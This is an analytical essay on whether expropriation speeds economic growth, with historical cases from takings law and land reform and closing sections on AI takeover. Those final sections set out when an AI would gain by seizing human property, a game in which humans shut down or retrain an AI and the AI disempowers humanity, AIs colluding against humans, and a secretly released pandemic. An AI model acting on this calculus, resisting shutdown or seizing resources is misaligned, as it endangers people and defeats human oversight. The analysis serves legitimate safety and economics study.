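David Albouy challenged the data in a 2012 comment in the same journal. He pointed out that 36 of the 64 countries had death rates taken from other countries, often on the basis of weak or conflicting evidence. The data also mixed death rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for labourers and for soldiers on campaign, who died of disease far more often. Once he corrected for these problems, the link between settler deaths and property protection became too weak to support a reliable estimate.

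Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that Albouy had dropped almost 60% of their sample, including all of Latin America, although there was good information about how Europeans fared there. They said that he had coded campaigns inconsistently, and that his result no longer held after modest corrections. They also showed that their own result became stronger when they limited the influence of the most extreme death rates.

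The reply makes it hard to dismiss the relationship, but the records are much too poor to support a figure as precise as sevenfold. Better records wouldn't resolve another objection. Edward Glaeser and colleagues argued in 2004 that European settlers brought education and skills as well as institutions, and that education and skills may explain much of the later income. Secure property probably makes countries richer, but nobody knows by how much.

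Even if the estimate were exactly right, it would provide little evidence about compulsory purchase. The United States received the top score of 10, although its governments take land from unwilling owners every year. The scores measure the risk that a government will seize a business, and that risk can be very low in a country that forces farmers to sell land for roads at prices set by a court.

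Barbed wire gives cleaner evidence on a smaller scale. In the 1870s, settlers on the American Plains could own land and still lose their crops to other people's cattle. They often had no right to compensation unless they had a fence, and wooden fences were expensive where there were few trees. Inventors perfected barbed wire that decade. It made fencing much cheaper and helped most where wood was scarcest.

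Richard Hornbeck's *Barbed Wire: Property Rights and Agricultural Development* (2010) compares counties with different amounts of woodland between 1880 and 1900. Settlement, land values and the area of improved land rose faster in the counties with the least woodland. Farmers there also switched towards the crops that cattle could damage most, and got higher yields from them. The large gains in these vulnerable crops suggest that barbed wire did more than save farmers money on fences.

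These farmers already had legal title to their land, but it didn't keep cattle out or get them compensated for trampled wheat. The threat came from neighbours rather than from the state, so of these cases, this one is the most similar to a firm taking other people's property. The cattle owner gained free grazing, but the whole region produced less because farmers planned around the risk.

### Why payment and expectations matter

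The studies agree more than they first appear to, because an unpaid seizure harms investment much more than a forced sale at a fair price. A workshop that earns $60,000 a year is worth $1 million to an investor who wants a 6% return. If there is a 2% chance each year that the government will seize it without paying, its value falls to $750,000, because the investor now needs an 8% return to make up for the risk. If the government would pay 80% of the value, the workshop is worth about $940,000, and if the government would pay in full, the workshop is still worth $1 million. Compensation therefore removes most of the harm to investment even when it is somewhat too low.

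Takings discourage new investment when they make owners expect to lose property in future. Taking land once for a railway on a published route gives a factory owner 50 miles away no reason to worry. But if a government takes a factory because it is successful, every other owner has a reason to invest less, even if the government never takes another. This may be why China could grow so quickly while underpaying many of the households whose land it took. The takings were unfair to farmers, who bore most of the losses, but they did less damage to growth because the people who built factories on the land could expect to keep them.

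In an experiment, Chen and Yeh hired 266 data-entry workers and had some of them type newspaper summaries of court rulings on takings. Those workers then thought the government was about 10% more likely to stop them from using their own property as they wished. Whether the owner or the government had won the case made no significant difference. If property owners react the same way, a ruling for the government worries them no more than a ruling against it, and the difference in growth must come mainly from the projects that rulings for the government allow.

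Courts help keep expectations stable by making governments pay and keeping takings within known limits. They can do this without hearing most cases. About 80% of acquisitions for federally funded transport projects in the United States settle before the government goes to court, since both sides have an idea of what a judge would award. Chen and Yeh warn against applying their results to countries where the executive is less constrained. The same law could do much more damage if officials could ignore the price a court set.

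Chen and Yeh also studied *regulatory takings*, in which a rule reduces what land is worth to its owner without transferring it. Examples include zoning limits on hotels and a shorter fishing season. Rulings that let governments impose such rules without compensation raised growth by about 0.2 points a year, with no sign of displacement or wider racial gaps. The same doubts apply to this estimate, but it suggests that governments can sometimes get the benefits of limiting property rights without making anyone move.

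Constrained AI can still use compulsory purchase where the law allows it. The growth penalty from respecting property is therefore the cost of paying owners plus the value of projects for which the law doesn't allow compulsory purchase. In today's American economy, losing those projects seems to reduce growth by at most a few tenths of a percentage point a year. Even if that effect grew fourfold, in line with the extra building in an automated economy, it would be only about one percentage point a year, compared with growth of 59% in Binder's model.

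That figure would be much too low if the law gave owners a veto over something with no substitute, or if courts took years to approve each purchase.

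## What do land reform and collectivisation show?

A road or a car factory displaces at most a few thousand owners, but in the twentieth century several governments overrode owners on a national scale through *land reforms*, which broke up large farms or gave tenants rights that landlords could not refuse. Taiwan redistributed 24% of its arable land in the 1950s, and El Salvador turned about 20% of its farmland into cooperatives in the 1980s. Economists have since measured what happened to harvests, and these reforms are the closest thing we have to a large test of whether an economy grows faster when the state ignores what owners want.

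Land reform is an imperfect test because reforms often came with war, revolution or foreign aid, which also affect output. Every land reform also took something from owners and gave somebody else new rights over the land, so if harvests rose, either change could be the reason.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's land reform has the best reputation of any. Between 1950 and 1961, Taiwan's rice yields rose by more than 40% and its GDP grew by over 7% a year. Many economists and historians have credited the reform with starting this boom.

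In 1949 the government capped farm rents at 37.5% of the yield, when a survey the year before had found an average of 56.8%. From 1951 it sold tenants public land, most of it confiscated from Japanese companies and settlers after the Second World War. From 1953, under a "land to the tiller" law, it made landlords give up any land above a ceiling of about 3 hectares for average rice land, and sold it to the people farming it. Landlords got less than the land was worth. According to Taiwan Today, they received 70% of the price in bonds that paid out in rice or sweet potatoes over ten years, and 30% in shares of state-owned firms.

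Kim and Wang (2024), in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*, separate the effects of transferring public land and landlords' land by comparing about 250 townships. The townships where landlords gave up the most land already had more industry and better infrastructure, so comparing townships by how much land was transferred would mislead. For public land, they instead compare townships by the share of land that Japanese owners had held in 1941. For landlords' land, they use the amount of land in holdings just above the 3-hectare ceiling, relative to the amount just below it.

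In the average township, the sale of public land raised rice yields by 6.1%, about a sixth of the growth over the decade. The land-to-the-tiller law transferred twice as much land but had no detectable effect on rice yields or output.

The state had taken the Japanese land years before selling it, so the 6.1% measures the effect of giving land to farmers, not of taking it from its owners. Much of the land had supplied cane to the state-run Taiwan Sugar Company, whose advance loans tied farmers to growing it. Once they owned the land, many planted a second crop of rice instead. The gain in total farm output was therefore probably smaller than the gain in rice, though township records don't show how much cane was lost.

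Kim and Wang think the land-to-the-tiller law failed to raise yields because it left farms too small. The law shrank the median farm from roughly 0.5 hectares to 0.2, which they calculate would grow 480 kilograms of rice a year, too little to feed one adult. But they use the calorie content of cooked rice, which is mostly water. Harvests are weighed dry, and 480 kilograms of dry rice would feed about two adults. That is still too little for a family, and women in these townships did move into factories, especially textile mills. But the small size of farms doesn't explain why each hectare produced no more than before.

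A likelier reason is that Taiwanese tenants paid a fixed rent. A tenant who owes the same amount of rice however much he grows keeps every extra sack, so owning the land gives him little more reason to work harder. The 1949 law had also given tenants written contracts of at least six years.

If land reform explains only a sixth of the growth in yields, other causes must explain the rest. Kim and Wang point to fertiliser, which farmers used nearly twice as heavily by 1961. About $188 million of American aid paid for supplies. New rice varieties also helped, including one that raised yields by 10–20% in field trials.

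### West Bengal

In the Indian state of West Bengal, many tenants were sharecroppers, who paid the landlord a fraction of the crop. A left-wing government elected in 1977 launched Operation Barga, a village-by-village campaign to register them. A registered tenant could stay for life and pass the tenancy to his children, as long as he gave the landlord 25% of the harvest. Landlords kept their title but received no compensation for what they lost. By 1993 more than 65% of the state's 2.3 million sharecroppers had registered.

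Banerjee, Gertler and Ghatak (2002), in *Empowerment and Efficiency*, explain why this could raise output even though nobody gained any land. In their model a tenant works harder the more of the crop he keeps. Suppose a farmer who keeps everything would produce 100. A landlord with a very poor tenant does best by taking half, so the tenant produces 50 and the landlord gets 25. If the law lets the tenant keep three-quarters, he produces 75 and the landlord gets 18.75. Output rises by half, but the landlord would not have agreed to the change because it cuts his income by a quarter.

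Secure tenure has a less certain effect. A tenant who can't be evicted has more reason to dig a well, but the landlord can no longer press him to work harder by threatening to evict him for a poor harvest.

Banerjee and colleagues compared West Bengal with neighbouring Bangladesh, which had a similar climate and crops but no such reform. From 1969 to 1978, rice yields rose by 9% in West Bengal and 11% in Bangladesh. From 1979 to 1993, they rose by 69% in West Bengal and 44% in Bangladesh. After adjusting for rainfall, public irrigation and the spread of high-yield rice, they estimate that the reform had raised West Bengal's yields by 18% by 1988–91, compared with 8% without those adjustments. The adjusted estimate is higher because Bangladesh expanded irrigation and high-yield rice faster, so it depends heavily on how much those programmes raised yields. According to 1cademy's *Banerjee,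 Gertler, and Ghatak's Study on Operation Barga's Impact*, a short teaching note, they concluded that the reform accounted for 28% of the growth in the state's farm productivity between 1979 and 1993.

They estimate that the reform raised sharecroppers' own productivity by 51%, assuming that sharecroppers farmed a quarter of the rice land and that the reform didn't change anyone else's yields. Bardhan and Mookherjee (2007), in *Land Reform and Farm Productivity in West Bengal*, checked this with records from individual farms. They also found that registration raised productivity, but the spillovers to farms without tenants were larger than the direct effect on farms with tenants. The 51% estimate is therefore much too high, and stronger incentives for tenants explain only part of the gain.

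The reform also created a problem that grew with time. Tenants could leave their tenancies to their children but couldn't sell or sublet them, so a tenant who grew old or found a better job had no good way to pass the land to a keener farmer. *Does Sharecropping Affect Productivity and Long-Term Investment?*, which draws on a listing of 96,000 households in 200 villages, estimates the resulting loss of efficiency at 25%, a figure it describes as conservative.

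### When the new owners can't sell

The Philippines had a similar restriction and a much worse result. Its 1988 reform capped most holdings at five hectares, gave the excess to tenants and farm workers, and restricted their right to sell it. In *Land Reform and Productivity*, Adamopoulos and Restuccia (2020) built a model of Philippine farming from pre-reform data on individual farms. In the model, the reform cuts average farm size by 34% and agricultural productivity by 17%.

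If the market decides who gets the land above the ceiling in the model, the loss shrinks to about a third of its size, which would be a fall in productivity of roughly 6%. So most of the damage in the model comes from the government choosing the new farmers and stopping them from trading land afterwards. The model assumes that better farmers run bigger farms, and the loss would be smaller if skill mattered less.

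El Salvador's land reform transferred estates to cooperatives. On 5 March 1980 the military government decreed that it would take all the farmland of anyone who owned more than 500 hectares in total. Soldiers and agronomists reached the estates overnight, before owners could split their holdings among relatives. The government promised to pay owners the value they had declared for tax, in cash and 30-year bonds. The cooperatives' members were the people who already worked on the estates. Each member had one vote, and selling land required a two-thirds majority.

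*Cooperative Property Rights and Development* (Montero 2022) compares estates whose owners had slightly more than 500 hectares, which were turned into cooperatives, with estates whose owners had slightly less. Because the limit applied to an owner's total holdings, one estate could become a cooperative while another of the same size stayed private. In 2007, 27 years after the reform, the cooperatives grew much less sugar and coffee and much more maize. Their maize yields were higher by about a third of the average, and their sugar yields were lower by nearly half of the average.

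Montero argues that cooperatives sold sugar and coffee centrally and shared out the income, so a member who worked harder kept little of the extra. Members could eat their own maize or sell it privately. This fits the evidence from West Bengal, where people also put more work into crops they could keep. But some of the estimates are shaky. The estimated fall in coffee yields is based on only 37 farms and is larger than their average yield.

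Overall, the cooperatives earned about 30% less revenue per hectare than private estates. But the margin of error runs from about 60% less to almost 50% more, so the study doesn't show whether the reform raised or lowered total output.

Montero also reported that cooperative workers had higher and more equal incomes. Kjelsrud, Kotsadam and Rogeberg (2023) showed that three-quarters of the income observations were duplicates. Once they removed these, the difference in average incomes was no longer statistically significant. The finding on equality still held, but Montero had also not applied his own rule of excluding estates with fewer than five surveyed workers. When they applied it to the corrected data, too few estates remained to test the finding. Montero (2023) accepted the correction. The mistakes didn't affect the findings on crops and yields.

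### Zimbabwe

From 2000, supporters of Zimbabwe's government occupied white-owned commercial farms, and the state then took most of the roughly 4,500 in the country. It offered to pay for buildings and other improvements but not for the land, and most owners received little or nothing. In 2020 it promised them $3.5 billion, but five years later it had paid only a small part.

The maize harvest fell from about 2 million tonnes in 2000 to around half a million in 2008, and tobacco production fell from about 237 million kilograms to under 50 million. The wider economy shrank by more than a third over roughly the same period, and by the end the country had one of the worst hyperinflations in history.

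Land seizures were one cause, along with the government's money printing, its price controls and several droughts. The seizures did some of their harm through the banks. Commercial farmers had borrowed against their title deeds, so when the deeds became worthless, many loans lost their collateral. The new farmers held permits or leases from the state, which they couldn't sell and banks were reluctant to accept as collateral. The economist Craig Richardson argues that the loss of title did far more damage than the weather.

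Some of Zimbabwe's farming recovered after the collapse. More than 150,000 households received land, most of them smallholders. In *Zimbabwe's Land Reform: Myths and Realities* (2010), Ian Scoones and colleagues describe many in Masvingo province who were clearing fields and buying livestock. By 2018 tobacco production had passed its 2000 level. Much of the crop came from small farms under contract to merchants, who supplied the credit that banks would not.

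That recovery shows that small farmers could grow tobacco well. It doesn't make the seizures good for growth, because production took 18 years to return to its 2000 level. If it had grown by 2% a year, it would have been about 43% higher in 2018 than in 2000.

### Soviet industrialisation

The Soviet Union under Stalin is the strongest case for growth through expropriation. From late 1929 the state forced peasants to hand their land, animals and tools to collective farms. It then took grain from those farms at very low prices and used it to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery.

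Soviet industry grew extremely fast. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2012), in *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?*, report that GDP per head rose by 80% between 1928 and 1940, or about 5% a year. Agriculture's share of the workforce fell from 74% to 54%. Output rose 4.5-fold for pig iron, ninefold for electricity and twentyfold for machine tools.

The economic historian Robert Allen gives the best-known favourable account of Soviet industrialisation in *Farm to Factory* (2003). He argues that Russia had far more people on its farms than it needed, so moving them into factories reduced food production only slightly. Planners used steel and machinery to make more of both. Factories had output targets and loosely enforced budgets, so they hired people whom a profit-seeking firm would have turned away. Allen estimates that consumption per head rose by about a quarter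 in the decade after 1928. The American economist Abram Bergson had earlier found little or no increase.

But even Allen attributes little of the industrial growth to the seizure of peasant farms. He simulated an economy with the same drive to industrialise in which peasants kept their plots and sold grain on a market, as they had in the 1920s. Industry grew almost as fast as it did with collectivisation. Collectivisation sped up growth a little, mainly by making the countryside so miserable that more people left for the towns. It also badly damaged farming. Peasants slaughtered their animals rather than give them up, and the numbers of cattle and of horses, which pulled the ploughs, fell by around half within about five years.

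Allen's argument is therefore mostly about reinvestment. Binder's model economy also grows fast because it uses machines to make more machines, but a government can encourage this reinvestment by taxing consumption, without seizing farms.

Cheremukhin and colleagues are much more critical. A later version of their paper compares Stalin's economy with one in which Russia continued on its path from before the First World War. They measure the barriers between farming and industry. A persistent wage gap, for example, indicates that something stops farm workers from moving to the city. Most of these barriers rose between 1928 and 1935, then fell below their Tsarist levels between 1936 and 1940. Productivity stayed mostly below its pre-1914 trend in both periods.

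By these estimates, Stalin's policies left people worse off by the equivalent of 24% of their consumption from 1928 to 1940, and better off by 16% after 1941. Someone born in 1928 had a net loss of 1%. An earlier version of the estimates, which Blattman (2013) quotes in *Was Stalin necessary for Russian industrialization*, put the lifetime gain for people born in 1940 at 16.5%, so any gains went to the generation after the one that bore the losses.

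This doesn't contradict Allen's finding that consumption rose, because he compares the late 1930s with 1928, while Cheremukhin and colleagues compare the same years with a Russia that had no revolution. The gain they estimate after 1941 is much less certain than the loss before it, because it assumes that the Tsarist barriers would have lasted for decades without Stalin. If another government had lowered them by 1941, only the loss would remain.

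These figures do not include deaths. The state kept collecting grain as harvests failed. In *The Years of Hunger* (2004), the historians Robert Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft estimate that 5.5 to 6.5 million people died in the famine. Other estimates exceed 8 million. The worst-hit areas included Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The state also deported about 1.8 million people in 1930 and 1931 as *kulaks*, its term for supposedly rich peasants.

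Famine deaths can even raise output per head. Six million people died, about 4% of the Soviet population, so if total output had stayed the same, output per head would have risen by about 4%. The estimates above also leave out the harm to people who died, because they describe losses and gains for a consumer in a growth model who always survives until the recovery.

### Does East Asia prove that expropriation speeds growth?

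Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China all reformed landholding before their economies began to grow quickly. Joe Studwell's *How Asia Works* (2013) argues that these reforms were a main cause of the growth. If so, one might conclude that economies grow faster when the state overrides owners.

China is the weakest support for that conclusion, because its boom followed a reform that reversed expropriation. In the 1950s the Communist government had merged family farms into collectives, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed the largest mergers. After 1978 the state let households farm collective land for themselves, which took nothing from private landlords because there were none left. *Why China Succeeds* (2026) reports that grain output rose from 300 million tons in 1978 to 450 million in 1990. The economist Justin Lin estimated in 1992 that the switch to household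 farming explained about half of the growth in crop output up to 1984, with higher state prices and more fertiliser among the other causes.

After the war, the Japanese state bought land from landlords and sold it to tenants. Inflation soon made the money the landlords received almost worthless. Arimoto (有本, 2010) reports in *耕作権の強化と農業生産性* ("Stronger cultivation rights and farm productivity") that the share of farmland under tenancy fell from 45% to 9%. But productivity didn't grow significantly faster in the prefectures that had had the most tenancy, where the reform changed the most. Taiwan's land-to-the-tiller law had the same result.

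South Korea supports Studwell's argument better. Yoong-Deok Jeon and Young-Yong Kim estimated in 2000 that its land reform had raised farm output. Inflation during the Korean War wiped out much of the value of what landlords were owed.

Comparisons between townships or prefectures can't show a reform's full effect, because they miss anything that affected the whole country equally. Kim and Wang acknowledge that Taiwan's reform may have prevented a Communist takeover, or made wealth equal enough that politicians backed growth instead of protecting a landed elite. Either could have mattered far more to growth than a better rice harvest. Nobody has found a good way to test this, though, and other countries' experience suggests that land reform alone isn't enough. More than half of Latin American countries attempted land reforms to create cooperatives, as Montero notes, and none of them grew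 like Taiwan.

East Asia's land reforms are decent evidence that farmers produce more when they control their land and keep what they grow. Breaking the power of landlords may also have helped in other ways, but the reforms don't prove that expropriation speeds growth.

### Taking land and giving rights

In the table, the output figures for West Bengal, the Philippines and Taiwan are estimates of each reform's effect, while those for Zimbabwe, the Soviet Union and China are only the changes in output that followed.

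| Case | Payment to owners | Who gained the land | New rights | Once or repeated | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, public land | None to the Japanese | Tenants, who bought it | Secure ownership | Once | Rice yields up 6% |
| Taiwan, landlords' land | Partial, in bonds and shares | Tenants, who bought it | Secure, but no sale for ten years unless paid off early | Once | No detectable effect on rice |
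| West Bengal | None | Nobody; tenants gained tenure | Secure, but not saleable | Once | Rice yields up 8–18% |
| Philippines | Cash and bonds | Tenants and farm workers | Sale restricted | One long programme | Productivity down 17% (model) |
| El Salvador | Cash and bonds, at declared tax values | Workers' cooperatives | Secure; sale by two-thirds vote | Once | Too uncertain to say |
| Zimbabwe | Little or none | Smallholders and political allies | Insecure, not saleable | Repeated | Collapse, then recovery |
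| Soviet Union | None | Collective farms | Almost none | Repeated every harvest | Farming fell, industry boomed |
| China after 1978 | No private owners left | Households | Right to farm, not to sell | Once | Grain up 50% in 12 years |

Output rose most clearly where the people working the land gained more control over it. How much the old owners lost seems to matter much less. Chinese households grew far more without taking anything from private owners, while farming suffered badly in the Soviet Union, where peasants lost nearly everything. In Taiwan, the land that had been tied to sugar gave the better result, even though the state had confiscated it years earlier.

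This pattern rests on only eight cases, so it is suggestive at best. The worst two also involved violence and disastrous economic policies, and nobody knows how Zimbabwe's farms would have done with secure titles and stable prices.

Giving tenants stronger rights often required taking something from landlords, but the state could have compensated them. In the West Bengal example, the landlord's income falls from 25 to 18.75, a loss of 6.25. The tenant's income rises from 25 to 56.25, an increase of 31.25. Subtracting about 15.6 for his extra work leaves him a net gain of about 15.6. He could pay the landlord 6.25 a year and keep more than half of that net gain, provided the payment was a fixed sum that didn't rise with the harvest.

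A tenant that poor couldn't make this deal alone, because one failed crop would leave him unable to pay. The state would have to lend him the money or carry the risk. Taiwan did something similar when it let farmers buy public land over ten years and pay in rice. Taking the land without paying for it saves the government money and spares tenants the debt, but it doesn't increase the harvest.

The gains from successful reforms were also small compared with the growth of an automated economy. An 18% rise in output, the highest estimate for West Bengal, equals a little over three months of growth in an economy growing at 0.59 a year. Repeated seizures can reduce output by much more than that, because people who expect to lose their capital stop building it up. Soviet peasants reacted this way within months, eating the animals they needed for the next year's ploughing.

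## Would an AI that ignored human owners grow faster?

Much of the historical case against expropriation assumes that the people who lose property also do the work and make the investments. Stalin's government, for example, still needed the peasants to bring in the harvest after it took their land. Once robots could run farms and factories, an AI that took them wouldn't need their owners, so parts of the historical case may not apply to an automated economy.

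An AI pursuing its own goals could seize other people's property, and so could a firm or government using obedient AI. An AI that took everything would not rely on anyone else to invest, unlike a government that seizes some factories and still needs the remaining owners to invest.

### Which costs of expropriation would remain?

Expropriation slows human economies largely because owners who expect to lose their property stop investing in it. This problem disappears once the taker owns everything and does all the investing, but it persists while other people own capital and can begin before the taker has seized anything. Shareholders who expected an AI takeover might spend their savings instead of financing robot factories, much as Soviet peasants slaughtered and ate their livestock rather than surrender it to collective farms.

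But fast growth would make owners less sensitive to small risks of seizure. A 2% yearly risk of seizure without compensation cuts a workshop's value by a quarter when investors want a 6% return, but by only about 3% when capital earns 59% a year. At that higher return, the yearly risk would have to reach roughly 20% to cut the workshop's value by a quarter.

Taking property from people who know how to use it can also waste their skills, which would be a problem for an AI early on. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect a first stage in which AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. An AI that turned those workers against it would risk much of that gain. Once robots do the work and can copy skills from one another, the AI would lose little by doing without people.

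Resistance matters for as long as humans can do serious damage. Salib and Goldstein point out that retreating armies have burned their own crops, and that people who expect to lose might likewise destroy what they can't keep. In one of their examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources. An economy growing at 0.59 a year could replace those resources in about four and a half months if the losses were spread evenly. But recovery could take much longer if people wrecked the few factories that make advanced chips.

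Guarding seized property uses machines that could otherwise make more machines. If guarding used 5% of the output available for reinvestment, it would slow growth as much as paying owners that 5% and letting them consume it. Theft therefore allows faster growth than payment only if the victims can't do much to get their property back.

Finally, seizing property can make the remaining owners, including other AIs, less willing to lend or trade. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese traders in general, because they couldn't recover a loan from a debtor in prison. AI firms that lend to one another could react similarly. This effect wouldn't arise if one AI controlled the whole economy, because there would be no other owners.

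### When the AI does the work

Taking from AIs can also hurt growth. Under present law, an AI company owns its systems and everything they earn. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a companion to Salib and Goldstein's article, compares this with serfdom and other forced labour. It cites research finding that ending serfdom raised Russia's GDP by nearly 18%, and that East German energy workers were less than half as productive as West German ones. Unfree workers have little reason to work hard or invent things, and they can't move to jobs where they're most useful.

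The comparison with serfs is weakest on effort. A serf gained nothing by working harder, whereas a company can train an AI to work hard without pay. Shirking would be a problem only if the AI had other goals and could hide its lack of effort. The argument about jobs applies even to obedient AI, because OpenAI is unlikely to let its best models do research for Anthropic. But AI companies already sell access to their models to almost anyone who pays, which solves much of this problem.

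Windfall Trust gives an example in which AIs with property rights consume half of all resources, and argues that faster growth would eventually make up for it. The evidence from serfdom doesn't support this, because a one-off gain of 18% can't offset the loss of half. In Binder's model, AIs that consumed half of output instead of reinvesting it would also halve the growth rate. Paying them would then have to double the maximum growth rate to offset this.

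### How much is there to take?

Seizing a factory that is already making robots does not by itself add to output. The economy grows faster only if the taker uses the factory better or reinvests more of its earnings than the old owner did. The taker can therefore gain far more than the economy does.

AI can't currently own anything legally, so humans own all the productive capital. By Binder's figures, this capital is worth about $34 trillion in the United States, including public infrastructure. Much of it, such as shops and offices, would be of little use for making machines. Even a useful building would be worth little more to an AI that seized it than a cheap new one. Binder explains why cheap, disposable infrastructure suits a fast-growing economy in an interview summarised by Forethought. If a firm discounts the future at 59% a year, the first five years account for about 95% of the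 value of a building that lasts fifty years.

To estimate the gain from seizing capital, suppose the taker starts with a tenth of the useful capital and reinvests everything it earns. Other people own the rest and consume half their earnings, so their capital grows at half the maximum rate of 0.59. These shares are illustrative. The last column shows how much growth the taker would skip by seizing everyone else's capital in that year.

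| Year | Taker's capital | Other owners' capital | Gain from seizing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 3.9 years of growth |
| 5 | 191 | 393 | 23 months |
| 10 | 3,650 | 1,720 | 8 months |
| 20 | 1.3 million | 33,000 | 2 weeks |

In less than four years, the taker would own more than all the other owners had at the start. After seven and a half years, it would own more than half of all capital without having taken anything.

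If the taker seized everything on the first day and reinvested all of it, the whole economy's output after ten years would be nearly seven times as high as if it had left the other owners alone. The ratio could never exceed ten, because the taker's own tenth of the capital grows just as fast without a seizure as all the capital would after one. Respecting property therefore delays this economy by at most 3.9 years. The maximum delay would be 14 months if the taker started with half the capital, and 7.8 years if it started with 1%.

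The delay arises because people consume part of what they earn, and that consumption is arguably the purpose of an economy. If they reinvested four-fifths of their earnings instead of half, a seizure on the first day would less than triple output after ten years.

The taker also has to win. Suppose a conflict destroys a fifth of all capital and the loser keeps nothing. At the start, the taker owns 10 and would have 80 if it won. If it cared only about its average gain, it would fight for any chance of winning better than one in eight. By year 10 it would need an 85% chance, and after about 12 years it would be better off not fighting even if it were certain to win. So the temptation to fight is greatest when the taker owns least and is probably least able to win.

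### Land and energy

Machines can't make more land, so growth doesn't reduce the gain from seizing it. If energy use grew in step with output at a rate of 0.59 a year, then after about 14 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. With solar panels that capture a fifth of that sunlight, the economy would reach the limit in less than 12 years. By then, seizing human-owned factories would gain the taker less than five months of growth, but human-owned land could be very valuable.

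If people kept a tenth of the Earth's surface for themselves, the limit on output would be about a tenth lower. While the economy is growing at a rate of 0.59 a year, a tenth of output is only about two months of growth, but once growth stops, the loss is permanent. People could reduce the loss by leasing out their land, and industry might eventually expand into space.

Davidson and Hadshar guess in *The Industrial Explosion* that shortages of natural resources won't stop growth, because people have always overcome them by using resources more efficiently, finding substitutes and improving mining. A reader objected that humanity spent most of its history at the limit of what its land could support. Both are partly right, since land shortages held back living standards for millennia but haven't stopped growth in the last two centuries. But an economy that grew a thousandfold in 12 years would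 have much less time to find substitutes.

### Can trade prevent a conflict?

The estimate above treats a seizure as a gamble for resources. Salib and Goldstein's game also includes what both sides lose if they stop trading. The first version of the game has no trade, and each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. Humans attack by switching off or retraining the AI, and the AI attacks by destroying humanity or permanently taking away its power.

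| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same payoffs, so attacking is better for each side whatever the other does. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. Promising not to attack doesn't help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce the promise.

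But courts can enforce small deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. If the AI can make contracts, own property and sue, each deal is worth 3 points to each side, and they can make another deal afterwards. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001 points, more than it could get by attacking.

This makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the AI expects humans to attack, it still does better by attacking too. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, a game in which each side does best by cooperating, but only if the other side cooperates too. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs legal rights would help, because it would show that humans intended to trade.

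The calculation leaves out interest, which matters a lot in a fast-growing economy. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just raise the number of deals needed to make peace the better choice. But suppose the AI can reinvest whatever it seizes at 59% a year. If the two sides make one deal a day, an endless series of 3-point deals is worth only about 1,860 points today, so no number of deals would beat 5,000. With a deal every hour, the series is worth about 44,500. Whether peace is the better choice therefore depends on how much the two sides trade compared with how much the AI could seize. The deals would also have to get bigger as the economy grew.

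Humans would need something to sell for all that time. They could sell resources that AIs value more than humans do, but that trade ends once the AIs have bought those resources. Salib and Goldstein think human labour could stay valuable even if AI became better at every task. An AI that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its chips for more valuable work. People don't need AI chips to live, so hiring them wouldn't use up scarce chips.

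But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of it would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. A rough comparison suggests that feeding human workers would be a poor use of scarce land. A tenth of a hectare of rice feeds about one adult. The same land covered with solar panels could run about ten robots, each doing the work of four people. Salib and Goldstein also accept that an AI would have no reason to cooperate if it were strong enough to defeat people with almost no loss to itself and good enough at everything to need no help.

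### Would AIs defend human property to protect their own?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that an AI could usually get more of what it wants by earning money than by stealing. An AI that only wanted paperclips could take a job and buy them, and a very capable AI would earn more. A plot to seize human property might fail, and it would be more likely to leak with each ally the AI recruited. AIs would also have their own property to protect. Newer models would soon make each AI obsolete, so even a powerful AI would have reason to oppose a rule that let the strong take from the weak.

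Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies that an AI may still gain by breaking the law whenever it can avoid being caught. An AI that wants paperclips can get more of them if it can own property, but it might get even more by secretly starting a pandemic that ruined its human competitors. Byrnes also thinks Barnett takes human psychology for granted. Nearly everyone wants to fit in and follow the norms around them, which helps keep most police officers and judges honest. If AIs lacked that motive, the AIs that enforced the law might be as willing to break it as any others.

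AIs could also agree to protect one another's property while taking from humans. Barnett's point about obsolescence gives them some reason not to, but only if they expect their successors to treat an outdated AI much like a human. The Portuguese example gives them a second reason, because robbing one group can hurt everyone who lends to it. That second reason would weaken as humans became a smaller part of the economy.

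Barnett notes that war wastes resources, so rational opponents can usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Byrnes answers that such a deal may amount to extortion. As humans grew weaker, AIs would offer them worse terms, until the most they offered was a painless death in return for not resisting.

Barnett also argues that as a group becomes weaker, others have less to gain by harming it. He gives the example of hunter-gatherers, who rarely stand in anyone's way. The example doesn't help him much, because they are rarely in the way now partly as a result of losing most of their land to farmers and states.

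A reader of Binder's first post similarly imagines someone building automated factories on an alien planet, where unimportant native animals sometimes live on top of something the factories need. The builder can trade with the animals, trick them, push them out or kill them, and GDP grows in every case. This is a good reason to fear an AI that doesn't care about people, but it is a poor argument that taking speeds up growth, because if the natives own very little, buying them out costs very little. For the same reason, growth alone wouldn't protect them, and they would have to rely on the AI's values or on somebody able to enforce the law.

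### How fast would the economy grow after a takeover?

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare economic growth with and without an AI takeover. They assume that without a takeover, the economy keeps growing at its historical rate of 1.75% a year, which doubles output every 40 years. They expect a takeover to raise growth to 20–30% a year, the pace at which computing power has grown, and they test rates from 5% to 40%. At 30%, output would double every 2.3 years.

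This gap comes from their assumptions about who makes decisions, not about who owns property. In their model, production depends on decisions by managers, politicians and generals, so growth stays slow as long as humans make those decisions. They define a takeover as a situation in which AI makes the crucial decisions and people can no longer intervene. But owners could remove much of this bottleneck by letting AI run their factories while keeping the right to take back control.

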